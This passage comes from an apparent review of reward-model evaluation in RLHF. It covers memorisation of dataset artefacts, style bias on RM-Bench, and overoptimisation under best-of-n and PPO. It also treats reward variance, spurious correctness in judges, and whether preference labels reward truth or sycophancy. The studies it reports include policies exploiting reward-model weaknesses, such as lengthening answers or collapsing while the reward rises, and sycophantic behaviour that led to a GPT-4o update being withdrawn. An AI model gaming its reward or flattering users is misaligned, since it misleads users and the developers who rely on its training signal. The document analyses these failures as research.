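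The reward models also memorised incidental features of how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the strongest influence on memorisation was which model had written each answer. The reward models were never given the writers' names, but they consistently scored some models' answers higher, and their ranking of the models nearly matched the users'. This works on average because better models write better answers, but it fails when a usually popular model gives the worse answer. The reward models judged such cases fairly well after training on them, but badly when the cases were new.

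In Community Alignment, a single model wrote every answer, so the reward models could not use its identity to predict preferences. They still did worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics. The researchers conclude that the reward models had memorised a trait of that wave through its prompts and preferences, though they could not identify the trait.

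The third pattern was that simple cues had too much influence on new pairs. In both datasets, length and complexity affected the fit to unseen pairs about twice as much as the fit to training pairs. The reward models usually ranked an unseen pair correctly when the preferred answer was longer, but had to memorise pairs in which it was shorter. A separate analysis of PRISM, in which an algorithm identified the features itself, also found that the pairs needing the most memorising had brief preferred answers, some a single word long. Similarly, the models readily learned to reward compliance but had to memorise the cases in which a user preferred a refusal.

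A held-out score can rise because the test pairs contain the same cues as the training pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out entire groups of users, or all the answers written by certain models, so that a reward model can't score higher by recognising users or models from its training data.

It is uncertain how far the findings extend. The main model has 1 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only added layers with about 2% as many. They repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, using ten subsets. They show the comparison for PRISM, where memorisation scores correlated strongly across the two sizes and the same features mattered most, but they draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. They also trained for three passes over the data, although validation accuracy peaked after one, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on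 Community Alignment, then fell to 63% and 69%. Developers who stop at the peak should see less memorisation. Training all the weights would probably increase it, according to earlier work the paper cites. The estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each pair was held out of only five runs, and the links between memorisation and features are correlations.

### When style favours the wrong answer

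The harm a cue does depends on how often it favours the worse answer, and ordinary preference data doesn't control that. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test that does. Many earlier tests took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* mostly takes both from GPT-4o.

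For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers induced it to insert a factual error. People checked that the original answer was right and the altered one wrong. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The safety questions include harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless requests that only sound alarming, which it should answer. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get 64% of the safety questions right.

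One chat example is about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer describes it as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong answer only replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer with an added phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply a 50.2% chance that the correct answer is better than the short wrong one and a 45.5% chance that it is better than the long one.

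Each answer in RM-Bench has three versions: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of them, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in three, and the wrong answer does in the other three. The table gives accuracy in percent for four reward models.

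| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

The model in the first row, which had the best overall average in 2024, lost 42 points of accuracy between the two extremes and fell below chance. Its accuracy was much lower still on mathematics (28.4%) and code (30.7%) when style favoured the wrong answer. SOLAR, a language model trained with DPO, leaned the other way and did best when the correct answer was the plainer one. Style can therefore distort a reward model's scores in either direction.

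A single accuracy figure does not show any of this, because it depends on how often style and substance favor the same answer in the test set. The model in the first row would score about 85% if the correct answer were the more elaborate one in 90% of pairs, but 68% if the split were even.

The last row comes from the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, the Skywork team. Their newer model does far better in the hardest column, at 70.1%, and its gap between the extremes is 22 points, about half as wide. Training on pairs therefore does not inevitably produce the failures seen in 2024. But 22 points is still a large effect for length and formatting, which have no bearing on which answer is correct. RM-Bench varies only those two cues, so a reward model could score well on it while relying on tone or another cue that nobody has varied.

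### What improves with scale

The best case for the pairwise loss comes from Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team. They took about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tracked the loss on other datasets during training. Most of the test pairs had new prompts, labels from a different source and answers from language models instead of forum users, which makes this test as severe as any split in the earlier table.

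On three tests in which the wrong answer had a planted flaw, such as a factual error or an off-topic reply, the loss fell steadily with more training data at all three model sizes. On six tests with checkable answers, in mathematics, code, science and instruction following, the largest model improved on all six and the smallest on none. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on some harder ones, including a set of graduate-level science questions.

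Learning to predict forum votes can teach a large model something about which answers are correct, even when the answers come from a different kind of writer. In a smaller trial with 800,000 pairs, the forum's topic made little difference. A model trained only on the mathematics site scored 83.3% on RewardBench, against 84.4% for one trained on StackExchange as a whole. The choice of forum mattered more, since Reddit pairs gave 77.0% and Quora pairs 69.0%. Accuracy on held-out StackExchange pairs rose with training, but that alone would not have shown which of the other test scores were improving and which were getting worse.

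Results on three tests of subjective preference did not improve steadily with more data, at any model size. The first test used the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The second, HelpSteer2, used labels from trained annotators who followed guidelines, and the third used labels mainly from GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style is the cause. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of held-out forum pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. Accuracy on the longer-preferred pairs then stayed roughly level while accuracy on the others rose, so the model came to depend less on length. If Arena visitors and GPT-4 still favour long, heavily formatted answers, a model that no longer does will disagree with them more often, even if its judgment of content has improved.

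To check this, the researchers combined each reward margin with the differences in length and formatting, using the weights that best fit the test labels, and recalculated the loss. Some drop in the loss is guaranteed, since the extra terms can be given zero weight if they don't help. It is more informative that the drop grew with training and model size on the Arena and GPT-4 labels, as expected if the explanation is right. After accounting for style, the 72-billion-parameter model also beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the Arena and HelpSteer2 labels, but not on GPT-4's.

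Style is a weaker explanation for the results on HelpSteer2, which has the most carefully made labels of the three. Accounting for style barely changed the results there, yet the loss also failed to improve with more data. Even after the correction, none of the three tests improved with more training, and Wang and colleagues leave open why. Overconfidence can't fully explain this, because the recalculation also rescaled the margins.

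### Noise or conflict

Perhaps the subjective labels are too noisy for a better model to do better on them. Some are certainly wrong. One Arena visitor asked whether a + c must divide b + d when a divides b and c divides d, and preferred an answer that claimed to prove it. The rejected answer gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. Wang and colleagues' model scored the false proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76. It ranked the answers correctly, but its loss on the pair is 2.67, almost four times the loss from guessing. Wang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, though, and a few chosen cases can't show how common such labels are.

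Noise alone doesn't explain well why a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs agreed with 62.8% of the Arena labels. If noise had set the limit, no other reward model should do much better. Earlier open reward models listed by Liu and colleagues of the Skywork team scored between 59% and 64%, but the team's own 8-billion-parameter model reached 70.6%. Although the evaluations may differ in detail, the labels evidently contain a pattern that the forum-trained model missed.

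Fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter models on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs. The one that started from the forum-trained model agreed with 65.5% of the Arena labels, and the other agreed with 62.2%. The forum pairs had taught the model something relevant to what Arena visitors like, although more forum data had not improved its predictions before fine-tuning. Forum voters and Arena visitors plausibly value many of the same things but weigh them differently, and a small set of new labels may be enough to adjust the weighting.

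Wang and colleagues favour real conflict over noise, partly because of a filtering experiment. They trained a model only on forum pairs whose labels contradicted another reward model's predictions. The trained model's predictions matched only 38% of the Arena labels, well below chance, so it had learned a consistent preference in the opposite direction. They take this as evidence that the rejected labels reflect real preferences. But random labels would have produced this result too, because keeping only the labels that contradict a given reward model creates a dataset that teaches the reverse of that model, whatever produced the labels.

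Collecting several independent labels for each pair would help separate the two explanations. If the labels are noisy, Arena visitors will often disagree with one another about the same pair. If the two groups want different things, Arena visitors will mostly agree with one another, as will forum voters, but the two groups will prefer different answers.

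## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better language model

Suppose that one in every 1,000 answers a policy writes is bad, such as a confident answer with an invented source. Suppose also that the reward model scores these bad answers above all others but ranks every other pair correctly. About 0.2% of random pairs include a bad answer, so the reward model's accuracy is about 99.8%. A test of 1,000 random pairs would include about two pairs it misranks, and about one such test in seven would include none.

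Best-of-n picks a bad answer whenever at least one of the n answers is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n. The last column of the table assumes that the quality of ordinary answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a bad answer has a quality of −5.

| Answers drawn (n) | Chance of picking a bad answer | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
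| 16 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.9 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −2.0 |

The average reward score rises with every increase in n. Quality also rises at first, but it peaks at around 50 draws and by 1,000 is far below that of an answer picked at random. This pattern is called overoptimisation. Every row uses the same reward model, so the model's accuracy can't explain the differences between rows.

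Later papers usually take the term from *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They also follow its method of treating one reward model's scores as the truth, because asking people to judge every answer in a long training run would cost too much.

Overoptimisation also occurs with real reward models and modest values of n. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had language models write 32 answers to each of many questions with checkable solutions, then used reward models to pick answers from increasingly large subsets. On a set of programming problems, many of the reward models picked worse programs, on average, from larger subsets than from smaller ones.

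### An early controlled test

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 pairs.

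For each combination, they measured how often the substitute ranked pairs from RewardBench in the true order. They also optimised a policy against the substitute and divided its gain in true reward by the gain from optimising directly against the true reward. A policy that gained 1.5 where direct optimisation gained 2 would score 0.75.

The correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which Wen and colleagues ran without a KL penalty. Squaring these figures suggests that accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation in results for best-of-n and 41% for PPO. But the most accurate substitute often failed to produce the best policy. The average of one divided by its policy's rank was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. This average would be 1 if the policy always ranked first and 0.5 if it always ranked second.

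This supports the claim that a more accurate reward model trains a better language model, because the reward models started from the same network and differed only in their labels. The evidence is incomplete, though, because randomly flipping labels makes a reward model less reliable in general but doesn't make it score a particular kind of bad answer highest. The "true" reward model also came from the same network as its substitutes, so they probably shared some shortcut features, which the test can't count as errors. And 90 combinations of only ten reward models provide much less evidence than 90 independent trials.

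Wen and colleagues also calculated how accuracy should relate to gains in true reward if each score is the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and on average half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. At 90% accuracy, the share is about 90%. Under these assumptions, more optimisation never lowers the true reward on average.

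Some of their best-of-n results matched this prediction. When the reward model trained on unflipped labels supplied the true reward, that reward hardly fell as optimisation increased. When a reward model trained with 15% of the labels flipped supplied it, true reward fell noticeably with nearly every substitute, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Such a fall requires errors that become more common among the highest-scoring answers, as in the invented example above, so independent noise can't produce it.

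The choice of test pairs affected how well accuracy predicted the results. For PPO, the best predictor was accuracy on pairs of a very good answer and a middling one, while for best-of-n it was accuracy on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model's errors among good answers matter more.

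The subject of the pairs mattered too. For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with results on mathematics prompts, while accuracy on chat, code or safety pairs had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. For PPO, even accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at only 0.15 with results on mathematics prompts. Thies and colleagues left open how calibration affects trained policies. In this experiment, it had almost no correlation with results (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO).

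### Human votes on trained models

Frick and colleagues used human votes instead of a simulated truth. They chose nine popular reward models with high scores on RewardBench and used each one to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the original model generated 16 answers. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and another, chosen at random, became the rejected one. They then trained each copy with DPO on the pairs selected using its reward model.

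For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine trained models with one another and with three untrained ones, without knowing which was which. Based on their 12,190 votes, the original model scored 1178. Four trained models did clearly better, scoring from 1200 to 1216. A fifth scored 1189, but its margin of error overlapped the original's. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, so voters detected no improvement from their training. The model trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest of the nine. The best trained model led the original by 38 points, which means it would win only about 55% of comparisons between the two.

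Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on a separate set of Arena votes predicted these scores best of the measures they tried, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. The researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so their scores on it differed little, which can weaken or even reverse a correlation.

The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain. With only nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it was the highest value among dozens of combinations of measures and prompt categories. The correlation rose to about 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area during training.

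The test votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so the experiment shows that a reward model that predicts one group's preferences well can help train a policy that group likes. Accuracy at picking correct answers to mathematics, science and programming questions predicted the final votes less well, and Frick and colleagues note that correctness and human preference don't always align.

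The training method also limited how much the policies could overoptimise the reward model. DPO used a fixed set of answers that the original model had written, so the policies never received rewards for new kinds of answers. Frick and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning may require a reward model with different qualities.

Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that a reward model's higher RewardBench score did not reliably lead to better results on Arena-Hard. Reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores partly by making answers longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher. The report concludes that a reward model's vulnerability to this kind of exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score.

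### Correct order with tiny differences

A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still make reinforcement learning very slow. Policy gradient methods, the usual choice, compare each answer's score with the policy's average score. They make answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely, in proportion to the difference.

Suppose a policy writes answer A half the time and answer B the other half, and A is better. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both rank the pair correctly, but the second produces an update only a hundredth as large. Multiplying all its scores by 100 would fix this. But if the second model also gives −1 to a terrible answer that the policy almost never writes, most of its score range separates that answer from A and B, and multiplying may be impractical because the −1 would become −100.

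Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy:

reward variance = ½ · average of (r(A) − r(B))²

The time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, however accurate the reward model is. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

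They also prove, for a simplified policy that learns a separate number for each answer, that a reward model with very low accuracy can train the policy much faster than a perfectly accurate one. For example, with ten possible answers, a reward model might score the best one far above the rest but rank the other nine in reverse order. It gets only 9 of the 45 pairs right, an accuracy of 20%, yet training on it moves the policy quickly to the best answer. A perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long if it gives the likely answers nearly equal scores.

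Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

In their main experiment, the researchers used a public reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward and a language model with 2.8 billion parameters as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from this policy and from other models. They also tested the true reward and a version of it with the same ranking but smaller differences between scores. The table shows five of these seven rewards after the researchers put them on the same scale.

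| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Learned from an even mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Learned from other models' answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| True reward with smaller differences | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

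Training on the reward in the last row raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, progress under the learned reward models levelled off sooner than under the true reward and sometimes reversed, so using them carried a greater risk of overoptimisation.

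After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's answers and −0.51 on other models' answers. This is no reason to prefer inaccurate reward models. Razin and colleagues say the relationship depends on which reward models one compares, and two of the seven rewards here combined perfect accuracy with low variance, one of them by design. An average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

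The variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, because it covers only answers that the policy is likely to write. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. A leaderboard that gives each reward model a single score can't reflect these differences. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

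### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy also counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts a reward model's errors by their effect on policy gradient training.

| Error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write the bad answer |
| A likely bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
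| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Benign, unless it was one of the best answers |
| A very unlikely answer gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time |
| A likely middling answer gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy can reach the best answer sooner |

The beneficial kind follows from how policy gradient methods work. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, the pressure to write an answer more often is

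pressure = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a middling answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The pressure towards an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the middling one, or about 26 times as much. The policy therefore moves towards the middling answer, and the best one becomes rarer. As the average approaches 0.8, the best answer has little advantage left, and progress almost stops.

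If the reward model wrongly gives the middling answer −1, the average becomes −0.98. The pressure is then 0.020 for the best answer and slightly negative for the middling one, so the policy moves directly towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best answer is rare enough at the start, the time saved by this error can be arbitrarily long. The proof covers a simple policy with a single prompt and answers that have nothing in common. When the middling answer resembles the best one, learning the middling answer can help the policy learn the best one.

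They found the same trap in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which is small and open. They gave it prompts with two added requirements, such as starting the answer with a verb. When one requirement was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both. But with some pairs of requirements, partial rewards worked where all-or-nothing rewards failed.

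Errors on unlikely answers can be benign in policy gradient training but not in best-of-1,000 sampling, as the example of the one-in-1,000 answer shows. Best-of-1,000 keeps the top-scoring answer however unlikely it was, so a rare error decides the outcome most of the time. Policy gradient methods weight each answer by its probability, so an answer that the policy writes once in 1,000 times has little influence on an update.

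The theorem from Shang and colleagues guarantees that a wrong score for unlikely answers has little effect, but only up to a chosen training time. The maximum starting probability it allows for those answers shrinks exponentially as that time grows. For example, take features of length 1, a training time of 1 (in their notation) and the largest possible error in the score. The theorem then guarantees that the policy stays within 0.1 of the one trained on the true reward only if the mis-scored answers have a starting probability below about 1 in 220,000. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is far too likely for the guarantee to cover.

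The theorem can't rule out that such an answer will cause trouble within that time, but it doesn't prove that one will. A run that samples 100,000 answers will include about 100 bad ones even if their share never grows, and each one gets the highest score. Each time training makes them more likely, the next update gives them more weight. Short training runs and small values of n therefore limit the damage from rare errors.

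Shang and colleagues used their categories to design a new measure of accuracy. It doesn't count a wrongly ranked pair as an error if the worse answer scored below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to make such an answer more common. They tested it by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, again treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to pairs with unlikely answers didn't consistently help.

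The same experiments support testing reward models on the prompts that the policy will train on, because accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on pairs with those prompts.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Researchers can check a generative reward model's written reasons as well as its verdicts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, with Qwen3-14B, a general language model used as a judge. The two had almost the same accuracy on three tests.

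| Test | RRM-32B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | RRM-32B: spurious correctness | Qwen3-14B: spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Arena votes (Frick and colleagues) | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

They then used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy received a reward of 1 when the judge preferred its answer to another model's, and −1 when the judge did not or when the policy's answer was much too long. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and general conversation improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but collapsed during training with RRM-32B. The judges' accuracies, which differ by less than a point on every test, did not predict the collapse.

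The last two columns show what Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose stated reasons miss the decisive difference between the answers. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation. One answer offers comfort and practical advice, and the other explains the brain's response to fear and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly prefers the first answer, but only because that answer has a bulleted list. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to add lists without giving kinder answers.

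A stricter score counts a verdict only if it is correct and its reasons match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gets 30.6% on this measure and Qwen3-14B 44.5%. Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.366 with the policies' average results, while the stricter score correlated at 0.947. The gap was similar on the other two tests.

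These correlations come from only seven reward models, and RRM-32B has a large effect on them. Without it, the published results give a correlation of 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. The argument for checking reasons therefore depends heavily on one reward model. RRM-32B's failure is the kind that developers most want to foresee, but one example can't establish how often the stricter score would predict such failures.

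The measure also depends on a single language model. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations and then judged whether other models' reasons matched them. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro itself, it had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on all three tests, between 1.6% and 5.6%. This may partly reflect good judgment and partly a tendency to recognise its own way of explaining things. For two of the tests, it wrote each explanation after seeing which answer was labelled better, so it would have justified even a mistaken label.

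Human annotators checked its decisions on 53 correct verdicts by Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 and largely agreed with it. This is a small sample from one test and one reward model. Also, a written reason may not be what produced the verdict, so a reward model could learn to give better explanations while still relying on the same shortcut.

The training results are some evidence against that last possibility. Lai and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-14B as reward models, rewarding one for every correct verdict and the other only when its reasons matched as well. The first model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The second reached 76.3% accuracy with 29.2% spurious correctness. Across the eight tests of the policy's abilities, the policy trained with the first reward model averaged 59.4 and the one trained with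 the second averaged 61.7. The second reward model was more accurate and also had better reasons, so this comparison can't fully separate the effects of accuracy and reasoning.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

High accuracy does not guarantee a good training result. For best-of-n, perfect accuracy on every answer the policy could write would be enough, but 99.8% accuracy may not be, and a test on random pairs can easily miss the difference. For reinforcement learning, even perfect accuracy is not enough, because small differences between scores can make progress too slow for the limited training time.

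High accuracy is not necessary either. None of the reward models that Razin and colleagues trained ranked more than 66% of pairs from the policy correctly, yet training on one of them briefly worked better than training on the true reward. For training to help, the answers it makes more common must be better than those they replace. A reward model can meet that condition while making many mistakes on other answers, but there is no reason to expect improvement from one whose scores are unrelated to quality.

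Accuracy predicted results fairly well in two of the experiments, but both had features that favoured accuracy as a predictor. Wen and colleagues compared reward models that differed only in their labels. Frick and colleagues used reward models only to rank 16 answers, so the size of the score differences had no effect. Accuracy was a poor guide in the experiments by Shang and colleagues, even though their reward models covered a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. Those reward models came from many developers, and the policies learned from the reward scores themselves.

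Developers can therefore rule out weak reward models by their accuracy, preferably measured on answers from the policy they intend to train. To choose among the rest, they need short training runs and a measure of quality other than the reward.

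## Whether preferred answers are factually correct

If annotators usually choose true answers over false ones, a reward model that predicts their choices should score true answers higher. This is the main argument for reading a low preference loss as a sign of factuality. It has three premises:

1. Annotators notice false claims.
2. They care enough about a false claim to let it decide the label.
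3. The reward model learns to penalise false claims, not some feature that usually accompanies them.

Even if all three hold, a label only compares two answers. An annotator who finds three wrong dates in one answer and one in the other will prefer the second, which is still partly false.

### When the less truthful model has the lower loss

A hypothetical dataset has two kinds of pairs. In 90% of pairs, both answers are accurate, and annotators choose the better-written one 80% of the time. In the other 10%, a plain true answer is paired with a confident false one, and annotators choose the false one 60% of the time. The table compares three reward models. All three give the better-written answer an 80% chance of being chosen in the larger group and differ only in the smaller one.

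| Chance given to the true answer in the smaller group | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (matches the annotators) | 0.518 | 78% |
| 50% (indifferent) | 0.520 | 77% |
| 60% (favours the truth) | 0.526 | 76% |

The first model has the lowest possible loss and the highest accuracy on this dataset, but it ranks the false answer higher in every pair that tests truthfulness. The third model's loss is only 0.008 higher, because few pairs test truthfulness and annotators are divided on those. On 1,000 held-out pairs, the 2-point gap in accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±2 points, so a developer might not detect it, and a developer who did would keep the first model, which is less truthful.

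Best-of-n sampling makes the problem worse. Four in ten annotators chose the true answer, but the first model scores the false one 0.41 higher, so a developer who draws one answer of each kind and keeps the higher-scoring one will keep the false answer every time.

Now suppose annotators choose the true answer 60% of the time in the smaller group. The first and third rows then swap figures, and the truthful model has the lowest loss. That loss is again 0.518, with an accuracy of 78%, so nobody could tell from these numbers which dataset produced them. The datasets differ in which answers annotators choose when truth and style conflict, and researchers have to study those choices directly.

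### Whether annotators notice false claims

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the tone with hidden instructions. In one version they told the model to answer assertively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", and in another they told it to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. Since the instructions could also change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error.

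The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers found more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written in the models' normal tone, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

As an attention check, the same study sometimes gave crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is off-topic but no less true, and the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Crowdworkers still marked these answers as less factual, which suggests that a poor overall impression affected their judgment of the facts.

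The researchers acknowledge that their own marks are an imperfect standard, because they weren't neutral judges of their hypothesis. The language models also date from 2023, and their errors may have been easier or harder to spot than those of current models. But the result is consistent with the difficulty of the task. Anyone can recognize a refusal, but readers may have to look up a date to find out that it's wrong. Agreement between crowdworkers was highest for refusals, at 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and lowest for factual errors, at 0.64.

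### How much a false claim counts

Hosking and colleagues also measured how much each kind of error affected people's overall opinion of an answer. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 answers. A different group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers fitted a regression to predict the ratings from the errors, dropping the weakest predictors.

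Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the ratings, and refusing a reasonable request lowered them most. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt lowered them much less. The four kinds with no effect, including harmful content, each occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so the experiment can't show whether people care about them.

Factual errors may have a low weight because the raters missed them, or noticed them but cared more about other things. The weight is also low partly because the factual marks were the least reliable, and measurement error in a predictor usually shrinks its weight in a regression. Factual errors may therefore matter more to people than the study suggests. But the reason makes little difference to a reward model trained on the ratings, because the labels contain little information about truth either way.

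*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 from visitors who compared answers by models with web search and could see the sources. In a Bradley–Terry model that included features of the answers, greater length and more citations predicted more votes.

For about 800 conversations, a language model then classified each cited page by whether it supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. One extra unit on the paper's normalised scale would raise an even chance of winning to 57.2% for supporting citations and 56.7% for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

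This suggests that voters weren't checking sources, since irrelevant citations should otherwise have helped much less than supporting ones. It doesn't show that users prefer false answers, because a claim with an irrelevant citation can still be true. Miroyan and colleagues also point out that it doesn't show that the citations caused the votes.

Another test in the same paper is more encouraging. The researchers hid the citations and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the ordinary Chatbot Arena. Voters showed no clear preference over all 544 comparisons. They preferred the version with search on simple factual questions (p = 0.012), but this evidence is weaker because the researchers examined several categories. The version with search probably answered such questions more accurately, but its answers also contained more exact dates, names and statistics, which can make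 an answer look accurate whether or not it is.

### What the reward model learns from the labels

Reward models can also learn to favour answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) looks for its source in 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the human choices from these comparisons.

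The regression correctly predicted the preferred answer in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Truthfulness, as GPT-4 judged it, made an answer more likely to be preferred. So did agreement with the user, which was consistently among the most predictive features. No feature changed the probability that an answer would be preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The labels contain information about truth, but truthfulness is one small influence among many, and a reward model can reach 72% accuracy without relying on it heavily.

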